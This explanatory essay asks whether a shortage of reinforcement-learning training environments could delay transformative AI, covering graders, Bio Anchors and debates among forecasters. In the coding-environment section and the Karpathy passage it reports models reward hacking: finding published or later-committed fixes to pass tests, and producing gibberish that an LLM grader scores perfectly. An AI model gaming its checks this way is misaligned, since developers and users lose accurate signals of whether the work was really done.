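# Could the difficulty of building training environments hold back AI for decades?

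## What a training environment is, and why forecasts of AI depend on it

A training environment is the setting in which an artificial intelligence (AI) model acts during its training. It includes the actions the model can take, such as editing a file or clicking a button, and how the setting responds. AI companies use environments to teach skills that models do not learn well from reading, such as writing software and working with spreadsheets. Research judgement and managing people look much harder to teach this way. Some writers conclude that a shortage of suitable environments could delay the most consequential kinds of AI for decades, even with plenty of computing power. Others think that money and effort would end the shortage quickly. The dispute matters for forecasts because the best-known forecast of the early 2020s covers computing power in great detail but barely covers environments.

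### How a model learns

A language model is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Training means adjusting those weights. *Forecasting transformative AI*, Holden Karnofsky's guide for lay readers, describes training as trial and error on a massive scale. A speech-recognition model, for example, produces a transcript of a recording. The training program compares it with the correct transcript and changes the weights slightly so that the model does better on similar recordings. After millions of rounds, the model transcribes reliably.

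Pre-training, the first stage of training a language model, uses existing text. The model reads part of a passage and predicts the next word, and the word that comes next in the passage is the right answer. The developer therefore needs a great deal of text but no setting for the model to act in. The model learns grammar, facts and a good deal of programming this way, but it practises continuing what people wrote. Pre-training does not test whether a fix the model proposes for a faulty program would work.

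Reinforcement learning adds that check. The model tries something, a grader scores the attempt, and training makes the behaviour in higher-scoring attempts more likely. Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at environment start-ups and AI laboratories. They date the current wave of this training to o1, a model that OpenAI trained on mathematics and coding problems with checkable answers. Laboratories have since moved to a much wider range of tasks.

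*Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Ajeya Cotra, 2020; TAI stands for transformative AI) sketches how the stages build on one another for a customer-service model. A developer first pre-trains the model on general text from the internet until it writes passable English, then trains it on transcripts of real service calls so that it predicts what a human representative would answer. In the last stage, reinforcement learning, customers or supervisors rate the calls, a second model learns to predict their ratings, and the first model learns to earn high predicted ratings. For a programming model, Cotra also proposed other sources of scores, such as whether the code runs without errors and whether it passes unit tests, which are short programs that each check one piece of the code.

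### One task that fits and one that does not

People in the field use the terms loosely, but Barber and Denain draw a workable distinction between an environment and a task. The environment is the set of actions open to the model plus the context that determines what those actions do, such as the files, the installed programs, and the state of a simulated application. A task is an instruction plus a grader. For example, the instruction might be to make a spreadsheet table of revenue by region, which the grader compares with a reference solution. A copy of a spreadsheet program might support hundreds of tasks, whereas a coding environment often has only one.

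Suppose the task is to repair a program that miscounts days in leap years. The builders take the program's repository, the folder that holds its code and the record of its past versions, and freeze it at a point where a test of the date function fails. They pack it into a container, a sealed bundle of software that starts up in the same state every time, along with an operating system and a programmer's usual tools. The model receives an instruction to repair the program. It opens files, changes some lines, runs the program, gets an error message, changes something else and eventually stops. The grader then runs the test that failed before and the tests that passed before. The attempt scores 1 if all of them pass and 0 otherwise.

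A single attempt is not much use, so the training system starts, for example, 64 copies of the container. The 64 attempts differ because the model chooses its words partly at random. If four succeed, the average score is 4/64, or 0.0625. A widely used family of algorithms compares each attempt with the others at the same task. The simplest version subtracts the average from each score, which gives a successful attempt 1 − 0.0625 = +0.9375 and a failed one 0 − 0.0625 = −0.0625. The update then changes the model's weights to make the steps in the four successful attempts more probable and the steps in the other sixty slightly less probable. The system repeats this with other tasks, and over many thousands of them the model becomes better at programming.

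If all 64 attempts had failed, or all had succeeded, every difference would have been zero and the model would have learned nothing. Builders therefore need tasks that the model completes on some attempts but not others. Several of the people Barber and Denain interviewed wanted a success rate of at least 2–3%, or one success in 64 or 128 attempts. At around 70%, a laboratory might discard the task and move on to harder ones. As models improve, an environment that worked well for training last year's model may be of little use for training this year's.

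A model can also pass the tests without repairing the code well. Interviewees described models that searched for a published solution, or found the human programmer's repair in later versions of the repository. This is called reward hacking. The attempt scores 1, but the model has practised looking up answers rather than fixing code. Even a genuine repair may be clumsy code that a good engineer would reject, and unit tests do not detect this. Developers can close such gaps one at a time, and the interviewees described many rounds of doing so.

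Running a team of twelve people for a year is harder to turn into a training environment. The actions are easy enough to list: write messages, set priorities, hire, settle quarrels, drop a project. But the responses come from twelve people with their own ambitions and grudges, who can't be run in a container like software. A developer could let other language models play the employees, but the trainee would then learn to manage employees as language models portray them. It is also unclear what the grader should measure. The year's profit depends on the market and on the previous manager's decisions, and a manager can raise it by wearing out the staff, with damage that shows up the year after. To make 64 attempts, the developer would need 64 teams in the same starting position for a year, and would get from them a single update of the kind the coding task produces once its tests have run.

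A training environment has to provide a setting realistic enough that skills learned there carry over to the real task, a score that rises only when the work improves, and enough attempts. Managing a team is hard to simulate, score and repeat, but a task can be difficult in only one of these ways. A language model can write a thousand short stories in an afternoon, but no test separates the good ones from the merely fluent. Researchers can reliably measure whether a drug prolongs patients' lives, but it takes years. Simulated websites allow quick attempts and exact scores, yet one laboratory researcher told Barber and Denain that many are hastily generated copies, too buggy to be worth training on.

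Developers who lack an environment for a task have other ways to train a model. The model can imitate recorded examples of good work, which according to the same interviews is more practical where good examples are easy to produce but a reliable grader is not. It may also be possible to split long tasks into short ones. In Karnofsky's example, a model that has had a million tries at writing a good next sentence may be able to write a whole essay by repeating that step, even if it has not had a million tries at essays. Management might likewise be divided into meetings, plans and appraisals, each short enough to practise. But the skill might lie mostly in fitting these together over months, which practising them separately would not teach.

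### The forecast and its assumption

In a 2021 interview with Daniel Filan, host of the AXRP podcast, Cotra, then an analyst at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, defined transformative AI as software with as much impact on the world as the industrial or agricultural revolution. By her measure, the economy would double every two and a half years instead of roughly every 25, which means annual growth would rise from just under 3% to about 32%. The definition doesn't specify whether the software is one program or many, or how it works internally. It also requires less than artificial general intelligence (AGI), which she uses to mean a program that can do everything a human can, as well as a human can. A system with large gaps in its abilities could still transform the economy, so developers don't need to build an environment for every human skill.

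Cotra's 2020 report, usually known as Bio Anchors, estimates when such AI might arrive. To get something she could calculate, she narrowed the question to the year in which a developer could afford the computing power to train one "transformative model", whose copies would have this effect if they were put to work everywhere. The calculation has two parts, the amount of computation required and the amount a developer could afford.

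For the first half Cotra used a formula:

training computation = F × H × (K × P^α)

Here F is the number of arithmetic operations the model performs for each second of thinking. Cotra put it at around 10¹⁶, about ten times her central estimate for the human brain. H is the training horizon, meaning how long the model must think before it gets feedback it can learn from. The last term is the number of times it needs that feedback, which grows with P, the count of adjustable numbers in the model (around 3 × 10¹⁴). K and α describe how fast it grows, and Cotra estimated them from theory and from the record of existing models.

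No one had trained a model anywhere near this size, so she took the human brain as proof that general intelligence is possible. She then used six methods, her "anchors", to estimate what it might take to match the brain. Epoch AI, a research institute that studies trends in AI, summarises her medians and the weight she gave to each.

| Anchor | Basis of the estimate | Median number of operations | Weight |
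|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | One brain's computation from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | Feedback within about 17 minutes of thinking | 10³² | 15% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | Feedback after 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | Feedback after 12 days to 32 years | 10³⁷ | 20% |
| Genome | As many adjustable numbers as the human genome has bytes | 10³³ | 10% |
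| Evolution | All the computation in nervous systems since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

The remaining 10% covers the chance that all six are much too low. The highest median is ten trillion times the lowest, which gives an idea of how little anyone knew.

The second half of the calculation projects trends forward. Cotra assumed that better algorithms would halve the computation needed every two to three years, that the price of computation would halve about every two and a half years, and that spending on a single training run would rise to at most 1% of the largest country's GDP. Karnofsky notes that, at the prices of the time, training a model of the required size on tasks that take days or months would have cost about a million trillion dollars, far more than the world's wealth. The forecast date is when the falling cost meets the rising budget. Karnofsky reports a probability above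 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2055 and about 80% by 2100. Epoch AI's summary gives similar figures, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100, and Cotra rounded her own median to 2050.

Strictly speaking, these are probabilities that the computing power will be affordable. The formula includes the number of times the model needs feedback and the computation required each time. It has no term for the labour of building the tasks, or for the possibility that nobody knows how to build them. Cotra told Filan that transformative AI might come later than her model implied because of "bottlenecks in terms of data and environments", even once the computation was affordable and researchers knew how they would train the model. Karnofsky gives a similar reason why the forecast could be too early. Developers must find a way to give the model a huge number of tries at the key task, and this may prove prohibitively difficult.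 In the fourth part of her report, Cotra also concedes that a fully precise estimate would lower the probability somewhat, in case datasets and environments are not ready when the computing power is.

She had reasonable grounds for building the forecast on computing power. As Epoch AI explains, computation has a standard unit, while data and algorithms do not. This is a reason to start with computation, but it does not show whether environments will be ready. Many methods that succeeded after 2010 were also decades old and became competitive only when researchers could run them on more powerful machines. That history is real but limited evidence on that question, because the successes came largely in fields where training material already existed: labelled photographs, text on the internet, and games with rules and a winner.

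The forecast could also be too late because, as Cotra pointed out to Filan, a collection of specialised systems might transform the economy before any single model could. She judged, without calculating it, that the considerations outside her model added less uncertainty than the model already contained, since its estimate of the required computation spanned about 22 orders of magnitude. If the transformation does come from a single large model, it must wait until the computation is affordable and the environments are ready. A 50% chance that the computation is affordable by 2055, combined with, say, a 60% chance that the environments are ready by then if it is, gives a 30% chance of both.

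Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 retrospective, concludes that a forecast centred on the 2050s "no longer seems plausible", and it attributes the miss mainly to algorithms. Cotra had expected them to become about 30% more efficient each year, but the measured figure was nearer 200%. Together with faster growth in computing power, this made the effective resources for training grow more than tenfold a year, where she had expected a factor of 3.6. When the analyst John Crox put the measured rates into a later version of the model, it gave a date of 2030 for AGI. These corrections all concern the supply of computation or how efficiently developers use it. They don't change the assumption about environments, but the people who build environments now have much less time to make it true.

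An essay on the forum LessWrong, *Data bottlenecks might stall AI progress for years*, applies the objection to one of the newer forecasts, *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI soon outperforms expert programmers at AI research. The research group Forethought argues in *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* that such shortages would slow a period of very rapid AI progress but not prevent it.

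## The case for a delay of decades

The following case for a long delay combines arguments from several writers, few of whom would accept all of it.

1. Training gives a model the skills that its grader scores, and few others. The AI researcher Richard Ngo argued from this in 2020, and Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, has since used it to predict which work AI will automate first.
2. Transformative AI needs some skills that nobody can yet score, or stage in a setting where a model could practise them. This comes mainly from greghb, an online commenter who has built tests for language models.
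3. The skills that models learn in existing environments do not carry over far enough to fill the gap. Ngo drew this from the history of game-playing programs. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel draws it from what AI companies now pay for.
4. Nobody knows which environments would fill the gap, so money alone does not buy them. Ngo and greghb both supply this.
5. The delay could therefore be long, however much computing power developers have. Karnofsky states this as a possibility. None of these writers states it as a forecast.

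### Easy paths and hard paths

Training on chess might never produce a model with general intelligence, even if such a model would play chess better than any specialist. Ngo explains why using the idea of a loss landscape, a map on which each point is one possible setting of a model's weights and height represents how badly a model with those weights performs in its environment. Training moves across this map in small steps, each in the direction that slopes down most steeply. Because each step depends only on the slope at that spot, training can end in a hollow even when there is much lower ground elsewhere.

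Suppose one small change to a chess model's weights would improve its memory for openings and win it twenty more games in a thousand. Another would give it the beginnings of an ability to plan, which is useful in business as well as chess, but win it only one more. Training would move the weights mostly in the first direction because it wins more games. After many steps, the model would play superb chess but still be unable to plan simple things outside it, such as a dinner.

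Ngo's easy paths hypothesis is that there are many environments in which generally intelligent models far outperform narrow ones and training leads towards the general models. His hard paths hypothesis is that such environments are rare, even among large collections of separate tasks, and that most training produces a model with only specialised skills. He assumes that training methods will stay fairly close to those of 2020 and that developers will not design much knowledge into their models. The second assumption follows the computer scientist Rich Sutton's "bitter lesson", that general methods using more computation tend to beat methods that rely on human expertise. Under these assumptions, what a model learns depends mostly on its environment.

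His main evidence is that researchers have misjudged environments before. Chess, Go and the strategy game StarCraft each looked like a task that would demand general intelligence. Programs mastered all three, and none of those programs could do much else. Anyone who now thinks they have found a set of tasks that leads to AGI should, in Ngo's view, ask how their position differs from that of the researchers who expected it of earlier tasks. (He also argues that human intelligence may have needed an unusual mix of conditions to evolve.)

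The games are weaker evidence than they seem, because researchers favoured them for being possible to simulate and score exactly, and most possible environments are not like that. The programs also had no information about the world outside the game. In Patel's October 2025 interview, *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, Karpathy calls the field's years of training on games a misstep. He had wanted an agent that did office work, and in OpenAI's Universe project he tried to train one to operate web pages with a keyboard and mouse. The attempt came far too early, because a network that starts by pressing keys at random almost never completes a task, so it almost never gets a score to learn from. Developers now train agents to use computers in much the same way, but they start from a language model. On Ngo's map, pre-training moves the starting point, and an environment with no path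 from one starting point may have an easy path from another. Ngo allowed for this by noting that the answer depends on the model and the training method as well as the environment.

Training on many different tasks could make a model less narrow, but Ngo doubts that any collection of tasks could come near the variety an AGI should handle. For example, he suggests that general problem-solving may become useful only once a model can use tools freely, and even the best video games of the time fell far short of allowing that. A model may also need thousands or millions of example theories to learn to produce new scientific theories rather than repeat old ones. Assembling them, if it is possible at all, would make progress considerably slower than if ordinary internet text were enough.

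One critic replied that the lack of a Go simulator had never stopped anyone from solving Go, and that researchers at the time lacked computing power, not tasks. Ngo conceded that his claim was much weaker as a description of 2020, but he was writing about the coming decades. He proposed asking whether researchers with 10,000 times as much computing power, and algorithms ten years ahead of their time, would know what to train on to get much closer to AGI. If not, environments will become the bottleneck unless someone works on them in the meantime.

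Part of that experiment has since taken place. Astral Codex Ten reported that effective training resources were growing tenfold a year, and at that rate a ten-thousandfold gain takes about four years. Developers used the gains first on larger models and more text, then on mathematics and programming problems with checkable answers. In his review of 2025, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2025), Karpathy writes that models trained on such problems learned to break them into intermediate steps and to switch between strategies, without being taught to directly. So researchers did find something to train on, and it produced broader habits than a Go program has. The hard paths hypothesis can now be defended only as a narrower claim about abilities further from checkable problems, such as judging which research question is worth five years of work.

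### Data that nobody has made

greghb aimed the objection squarely at Bio Anchors, in a comment under Karnofsky's reply to Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the report's critics. To greghb the weakest part of the report was Cotra's brief allowance for datasets and environments not being ready, because it put what might be the main obstacle into a footnote.

In the comment, greghb argues that OpenAI was lucky with GPT-3, its large language model of 2020. People had already written, for other reasons, the text needed to pre-train it, so the company had an obvious use for any extra computing power. If progress from text stops short of general intelligence, no comparable stock of ready-made data exists. The only upper limit greghb could put on the data that AGI might need was the complete history of life on Earth. *RL Environments and RL for Science*, by the chip and AI research firm SemiAnalysis, draws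 the same contrast for current methods: pre-training data came from the internet, whereas developers have to build most reinforcement learning tasks from scratch.

Another commenter answered that money can usually buy data. greghb agreed for some kinds, such as matching texts in two languages or video with written descriptions, but said the general claim reflected selection bias, because the well-known cases are those where data was easy to produce. Suppose transformative AI needs a thousand skills and developers can buy good data for four hundred of them. All past purchases will have been for those four hundred, so even a perfect record of success would give no information about the other six hundred. This is a good reason not to extrapolate from past purchases, but it isn't evidence that the remaining skills are out of reach, and laboratories have since kept adding kinds of task that they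 could not previously score.

The rest of greghb's case concerns measurement. Training improves a model's score on some measure, and nobody had a measure of general competence. Researchers scored language models by perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts real text. Models plainly lower their perplexity by learning grammar. They could also lower it a little by learning physics, because some textbooks print exercises in one chapter and the answers at the back, and a model that could do the exercises would predict the answers better. Neither greghb nor anyone else could tell whether existing text gave a strong enough signal for models to learn physics this way. The other commenter defended perplexity by citing an essay that relied on two small comparisons with human ratings, one with 8 data points and one with 24. The raters judged only whether the output seemed human-like.

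greghb doubted that models were learning any physics at all, going by the output of GPT-3, and doubts of that sort have aged badly. By October 2026 Karpathy was remarking, according to Business Today's *Only 5,000 people have access to AI agents*, that mathematicians might be poring for a while over 722 AI-written manuscripts on frontier mathematics. But mathematics is a subject in which a grader can check many answers, so the success fits greghb's principle that developers can train what they can measure. The converse, that they cannot train what they cannot measure, is too strong if one takes it literally. Pre-training gave models plenty of abilities that no one had scored separately, grammar among them. What does follow is that developers who can't measure a skill can't aim at it, and can't easily tell whether they are getting closer.

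Karnofsky later agreed with greghb in the thread on most of the disputed points. He thought datasets and environments could plausibly be a major obstacle to transformative AI, and said Bio Anchors would be much stronger if it covered them in more depth. He considered this one of the most compelling objections to the report, more compelling than those Yudkowsky had focused on. He was still sympathetic to the report's overall estimates, largely because he expected people to work hard on environments once computing power was no longer scarce.

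### The worry since laboratories began buying environments

Karpathy argues that neural networks automate what somebody can verify, whereas ordinary software automates what a programmer can specify, as zby records in *The verifiability gradient*. In another passage, quoted by Willison, he says the environment must be resettable, so that the model can start again; efficient, so that it can make many attempts; and rewardable, so that an automated process can score each one. Repairing a program meets all three conditions, while managing a team doesn't meet any of them.

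Even where the conditions hold, Karpathy thinks that reinforcement learning wastes most of what happens in an attempt. In the Patel interview he describes a model that makes a hundred attempts at a mathematics problem and gets three right. Training then reinforces every step of those three, including the wrong turns. He compares this to sucking supervision through a straw. A pass-or-fail score carries at most one bit of information, and when 4 attempts in 64 succeed, it carries about a third of a bit on average. Training on coding tasks makes up for this with huge numbers of attempts, but a task that takes a year would yield the same fraction of a bit only once a year. Patel contrasted this with a founder who finds out after ten years whether her business has succeeded. She has learned a great deal by then, whereas reinforcement learning would only make her slightly more inclined to repeat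 everything she did in the decade.

A developer could score each step of a solution instead, but Karpathy says it isn't obvious how a program should award partial credit. Laboratories have tried using language models as graders, but he expects a model in training to find answers that such a grader overrates. He recalls a run in which the scores on mathematics problems suddenly became perfect. The answers began sensibly and then turned into "dhdhdhdh", a string that wasn't in the grader's training data and that it happened to rate at 100%. Developers can train the grader to reject this string, but there will always be others that it overrates. He guessed that training against such a grader works for 10 or 20 training steps, but not for 100 or 1,000.

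Patel asked Karpathy why AI had earned so much more from programming than from other work. Karpathy pointed out that code is text, and that programmers already had tools for displaying and checking changes to it, whereas nothing comparable exists for slides. Patel replied that models also struggled with tasks that involve only language. His friend Andy Matuschak had tried to get them to write good prompts for flashcards, using worked examples, further training and retrieval of reference material, and never got cards he was happy with. This is one person's experience with the models of 2025, but it is useful because a model can write flashcards in seconds and try again as often as needed. The obstacle must therefore be the lack of either a good way to score the cards or the ability to learn from a few corrections.

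Patel's own argument is mainly about learning. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* he poses a dilemma for people who expect AGI soon and are also enthusiastic about reinforcement learning. Start-ups are building environments that teach models to navigate a browser or build financial models in Excel. He argues that this work is pointless if models will soon learn on the job as people do, without rehearsing with every piece of software they may ever have to use. If models won't soon learn this way, he argues, AGI is not imminent.

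Patel's best example comes from a dinner with a biologist and an AI researcher. The biologist said part of her work was looking at slides to decide whether a dot was a macrophage, a type of immune cell, or only looked like one. The researcher replied that image classification was a textbook problem and that they could easily train for it. Patel agrees, but argues that laboratories prepare slides differently and that a worker does perhaps a hundred things a day that depend on judgement and local knowledge. Building a training set-up for each task would cost more than it saved.

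Patel's shortage differs from greghb's, in which nobody knows how to build environments for certain important skills. Patel thinks a developer could build almost any of the environments needed, but there are far too many to build them all. Building more would never end this shortage, but a better learning method would end it almost immediately. He therefore thinks the companies are pursuing the wrong goal, while greghb thought almost nobody had one.

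Patel also reads the companies' spending as a sign of what they believe. He argues that a laboratory that expected to automate AI research soon would not need to teach its models to make a consultant's PowerPoint slides, so doing this shows that it expects models to keep generalising poorly. I find this less convincing than the macrophage example. Consultants pay for slides this year, and a company with large bills has reason to sell to them regardless of what it expects of its research in three years. Patel also considers the reply that the environments are a stopgap until an automated researcher invents a better way to learn. He finds it very implausible that a system without a child's ability to learn would solve a problem that has occupied people for most of a century.

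### How long a delay each writer expects

| Writer | Stated expectation |
|---|---|
| Ngo, 2020 | AGI later than one would otherwise expect; no figure |
| greghb | Possibly more than 50 years, if researchers really are stumped; no settled estimate |
| Karnofsky, about 2021 | Transformative AI by 2060 with 50% probability, by 2100 with two in three |
| Karpathy, October 2025 | AGI in about a decade |
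| Patel, December 2025 | AGI in one or two decades; human-level learning on the job in 5 to 10 years |

Only greghb comes close to saying that the difficulty of building environments could delay AI by decades. Asked whether a lack of progress on data implied 50-year timelines, greghb answered that they might be even longer if the field had stalled because nobody had any idea how to proceed, but was not sure this had happened.

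Karnofsky takes the possibility seriously but does not expect it. In *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines* he writes that transformative AI could take a very long time if environments for some crucial tasks prove extremely hard to get. He also thought that the 15 years to 2036 might be too short to assemble the right ones. He gives a one-in-three chance that transformative AI does not arrive this century. Bio Anchors put the chance that the computing power would be affordable by 2100 at about 80%, so his estimate that transformative AI will arrive by then is some 13 points lower. That difference has to account for every obstacle outside the model and the burden of proof he places on any claim this large, while also allowing for breakthroughs that would bring the date forward.

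Karpathy based his ten-year forecast on experience rather than calculation. He judged the remaining problems difficult but tractable, and said that averaging them out "just feels like a decade". This shouldn't be taken as his present view. In The Decoder's *Former Tesla AI chief Andrej Karpathy now codes "mostly in English"*, he reports writing about 80% of his code by hand in November 2025 and leaving about 80% to agents in December. The Decoder's *Andrej Karpathy says programming is "unrecognizable" now that AI agents actually work* quotes him two months later as saying that agents still need human direction, judgement and taste, which are among the hardest things to score. Dubach's *Karpathy's Software 3.0 Playbook* reports that by April 2026 he expected AI to automate everything eventually, with verifiability mainly determining what is automated first. He joined Anthropic the following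 month.

None of these dates is strictly a delay, which would be how much later AGI arrives than it would have if suitable environments had been available. Patel's forecast does allow a rough upper limit on that delay. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), he reports that Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of *AI 2027*, expects superintelligence in 2027, and that the researcher Ege Erdil has a median of 2040 for full automation. Patel's own range is one or two decades, or about 2035 to 2045. If missing environments explained the entire difference between Patel and Kokotajlo, they would account for 8 to 18 years. On Patel's view their share would be smaller, because he blames the learning method at least as much as the environments.

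The case for a delay of decades therefore depends on developers not knowing which environments would work. If they knew, the delay would last only as long as the building took. greghb saw why it is hard to go further and predict the length of the delay: progress on datasets had been close to zero for ten years, and nobody has a good way to predict when such a trend will change. Progress could have stayed that slow for another fifty years or sped up within two. Within a few years of the exchange, laboratories were training on thousands of checkable problems.

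## The case that the delay would be short

Some people expect a short delay because they think developers will build the missing environments once little else is holding them back. Another reason people give is that better learning methods will make most of those environments unnecessary. Many people hold both views. The first depends on developers knowing what to build, since money does little for them otherwise, and the second depends on somebody inventing a better learning method.

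### Building the missing environments

Daniel Kokotajlo told greghb in a comment that money can usually buy data, and he supported this with a calculation. A company that spends $10 billion on computation for one training run could spend a tenth as much on people. That would pay 2,000 trained professionals $100,000 a year for five years to build environments and to collect and select data. The company would probably be doing several large training runs, and it would already have staff and products that gather data.

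The sum comes to 10,000 years of work. If an expert needs a week to write a task, build its grader and close the obvious loopholes, and works 50 weeks a year, the company would end up with 500,000 tasks. That is a great many for a skill like repairing programs. The company would get much less from the same work on a skill like managing a team, because the experts would not know what the grader should measure. greghb objected that nobody can estimate a date by assuming that research money will solve this part of the puzzle. Kokotajlo answered that the problem had proved too hard only for the effort made so far, and might not be much harder than that.

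He also argued that spending money needn't produce data for every task, because data for one transformative task would be enough. If there are ten such tasks, each with an independent 20% chance that developers can get the data, the chance that they get it for at least one is 89%. But greghb suspected that most transformative tasks reduce to one another. For example, a system that can answer any question can also translate, because a user can ask it how to say a passage in French. In that case the same obstacle blocks all ten tasks, and the chance stays near 20%. greghb called this argument far from tight. Karnofsky also found it odd that such transformations have been so rare in history if automating any one of five or more independent tasks could transform the world.

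Kokotajlo thought Bio Anchors already partly allowed for the problem. Cotra had left 10% of the total weight outside her six anchors, and he read about half of that as the chance of a severe shortage of data or environments. Anyone who thought 5% was too low could raise it to 25%. If the other weights shrink in proportion, a 50% chance of transformative AI by 2055 falls to about 39%.

Karnofsky expected effort to move to environments once computing power was plentiful. He also pointed out that several decades is a very long time, and that this century will probably see most of the work ever done on transformative AI. If there is a way that isn't prohibitively difficult, he expected people to find it.

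This weakens greghb's point about ten years without progress, because a problem that few people are working on can go unsolved for a decade even if it isn't very hard. It doesn't show that there is an affordable way to build the environments, though. To argue that there is, Karnofsky pointed to the amount of human work that people already record. The internet holds information about many sides of human life, and AI can help to find and clean it. Developers can also record researchers, contractors and volunteers at work, or design products that collect data as people use them, as voice assistants do. He thought science and engineering were particularly suited to this because so much of the work is digital, and automating them might be enough to transform the economy.

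Records show what people produced better than how they produced it. Forethought gives the example of a developer that has finished financial models in Excel but no step-by-step record of an analyst building one. Screen recordings would fill that gap and give an AI model something to imitate, but they would not show whether a new attempt was any good. An AI model trained this way might come close to the people it imitates, which could be enough for a lot of office work, but it would have no obvious way to surpass them.

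The first commenter on Ngo's *Environments as a bottleneck in AGI development* (2020) went further and denied that there was a shortage of environments. Besides the remark about Go simulators, the commenter listed other problems that were still unsolved. Researchers used a set of 57 Atari games as a standard test, and nobody failed it because they lacked a few hundred more games. OpenAI's Universe project had plenty of tasks and still failed. GPT-3 finished training before going through all its text once. When a program can simulate the task, computing power also produces the data. AlphaZero, which learned board games by playing them, mastered chess in four hours of training, according to *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, an article in the news outlet Transformer.

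Ngo replied that researchers can be busy with the environments they have and still be held back by the lack of better ones. He suggested, for example, that existing methods might get much further on the text used for GPT-3 if someone marked which passages reasoned well and which badly. A shortage like this is easy to overlook because nobody waits for an environment that nobody has thought of. The later gains from checkable mathematics and programming problems suggest that better environments were possible, though they took about four years to find.

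Steady building may not bring sudden leaps either. In *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up* (September 2025), which also appeared on the blog of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, Ryan Greenblatt mostly dismissed the hope that properly made environments would lift AI progress above its trend in the next round of training. He expected a reasonably steady pace. The trend was already fast, and extending it naively implied that within three years AI would complete half of the tasks that take a professional a month, provided the tasks were self-contained and easy to check. Those conditions exclude most of the work that greghb and Ngo were worried about. For work that meets them, better environments may be part of what keeps the trend going, so a forecaster who extends the trend and then adds further progress for better environments may be counting them twice.

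### Learners that need fewer environments

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies brain algorithms, told Ngo that GPT-3 had the wrong architecture, not the wrong environment. A network's architecture is how its parts are arranged and how information passes between them. GPT-3 was a Transformer, an architecture first developed for language. Byrnes thought that no Transformer, however large, could reason, because reasoning requires a system to build and test explanations of its situation while it is running. He expected someone to invent an architecture and a learning algorithm suited to this, and thought that such a system would become an AGI if trained on the same text as GPT-3. He was not very confident, and described his reasons as hazy.

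Ngo accepted that a better architecture learns more from the same material, but he argued that what a model learns comes from its environment. If GPT-3 could predict text so well without (arguably) being able to reason, then predicting text does not require reasoning, just as chess turned out not to require general intelligence. A new architecture would then have no more need to reason than the old one, unless its designers built reasoning in, and Ngo doubted that they could. Still, he said GPT-3 had moved him towards thinking that the environment mattered less than he had supposed.

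Later events fit Ngo's side of this exchange better. Developers improved the Transformer but did not replace it, and the habits that models learned from checkable problems suggest that a Transformer could learn a good deal of reasoning, given the right training tasks. But a different kind of learner might have picked up the same habits from text alone, or from far fewer tasks.

Kokotajlo pointed out to greghb that people become generally intelligent through ordinary life, with some books and conversation, without anyone building them hundreds of thousands of graded tasks. greghb answered that evolution had prepared the brain long before birth. Bio Anchors is about Transformers, which lack that preparation and would not become intelligent from an ordinary childhood. Kokotajlo thought researchers might study the brain and copy what evolution had produced, or might find that much of the brain's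 complexity is unnecessary. greghb didn't deny this, but said that it amounted to a forecast of better algorithms, whereas Bio Anchors assumed that computing power was the main thing AI lacked.

Karnofsky took greghb's side and suggested how the two positions might fit together. He expected developers to start with random weights and train a network extensively until it could learn like a person. That training would do the job that evolution did for the brain. A commenter on another of his essays made a similar point about GPT-3, which needed an enormous amount of text but might then pick up a new name or fact from a single mention. New skills would still have taken a great deal of further training.

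Forethought estimates that today's language models are trained on 100,000 to a million times as many tokens (words or pieces of words) as a person ever processes. For environments, this total matters less than how much more data a trained model needs to learn each new skill. If a fully trained model could learn accountancy from a few weeks beside an accountant, developers would not need an accountancy environment, however much text the model had read beforehand. People can learn this efficiently, so it is possible, but we can't infer from that how long it will take to build a machine that can.

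### Forethought's answer

In its article of 8 September 2026, Forethought gives a reason to expect the discovery soon after AI takes over AI research. It divides data shortages into three kinds. A shortage of quantity means a developer needs more of the data it already has, such as more coding tasks of the same difficulty. A shortage of quality means the data covers the right skill but at too low a level, so the developer needs harder tasks or expert solutions. A shortage of coverage means the developer has no data for a skill, such as operating factory machines. The lack of environments for management is mainly a shortage of coverage.

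The article then describes three periods of AI development. In the first, developers scale up current methods until AI matches human AI researchers. In the second, a software intelligence explosion, AI systems improve AI software faster and faster while computing power stays roughly the same. In the third, AI learns the thousands of specific jobs in the rest of the economy.

The explosion begins roughly when a company's AI systems alone would make progress as fast as its human researchers alone. AI and people have different strengths, so together they might do ten times the intellectual work that people do alone. If such work accounts for about half of research progress and computing power for the rest, software would improve about three times as fast (the square root of ten). Forethought estimates that overall AI progress would be about twice as fast, and calls these figures very rough.

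Forethought does not expect a shortage of data to stop the explosion. Software progress, as forecasters measure it, means getting the same ability from less computation and less data, and researchers can use one dataset for many experiments. Increasingly capable AI systems doing the research would then look for a learning method that needs no more real-world data than a person does. They could design new training algorithms, improve in-context learning (in which a model learns from material in its input without changing its weights), generate artificial training data from a small amount of real data, or search for an entirely new approach. Forethought is unsure that new training algorithms alone would reach human efficiency, but expects some combination of these approaches to do so.

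All this would happen inside a data centre, mostly on digital tasks, and AI systems have trouble with tasks unlike those they were trained on. Forethought replies that learning algorithms transfer well to new domains, even though trained models don't. A network trained on chess can't play Go, but the algorithm that trained it can train another network to play Go. A physicist can't practise medicine, but could have learned it with the same brain. The Transformer was first used for text and is now also used for images, audio and controlling robots.

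The machine examples support the argument less than they seem to. AlphaZero learned each game by playing it a vast number of times in an exact simulator, and the Transformer needs a great deal of data in every field where people use it. They show that an algorithm that learns from plentiful data in one field can do the same in another. Forethought's argument requires an algorithm that learns from scarce data in every field, and the human brain is the only example. It is an impressive example, since people can learn abstract mathematics even though they did not evolve to do it. Developers could also test for transfer while developing a method on coding and mathematics, by trying it on the online game World of Warcraft, accounting software and government computer systems, and revising it until it worked on all of them.

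Such a learner would still need some experience of each job. Forethought calculates that if 1,000 people in an occupation recorded their screens and wore head cameras for four months, the recordings would give AI about 300 years of experience. The AI would have to learn skills specific to one position by shadowing the person in that position, as an apprentice does.

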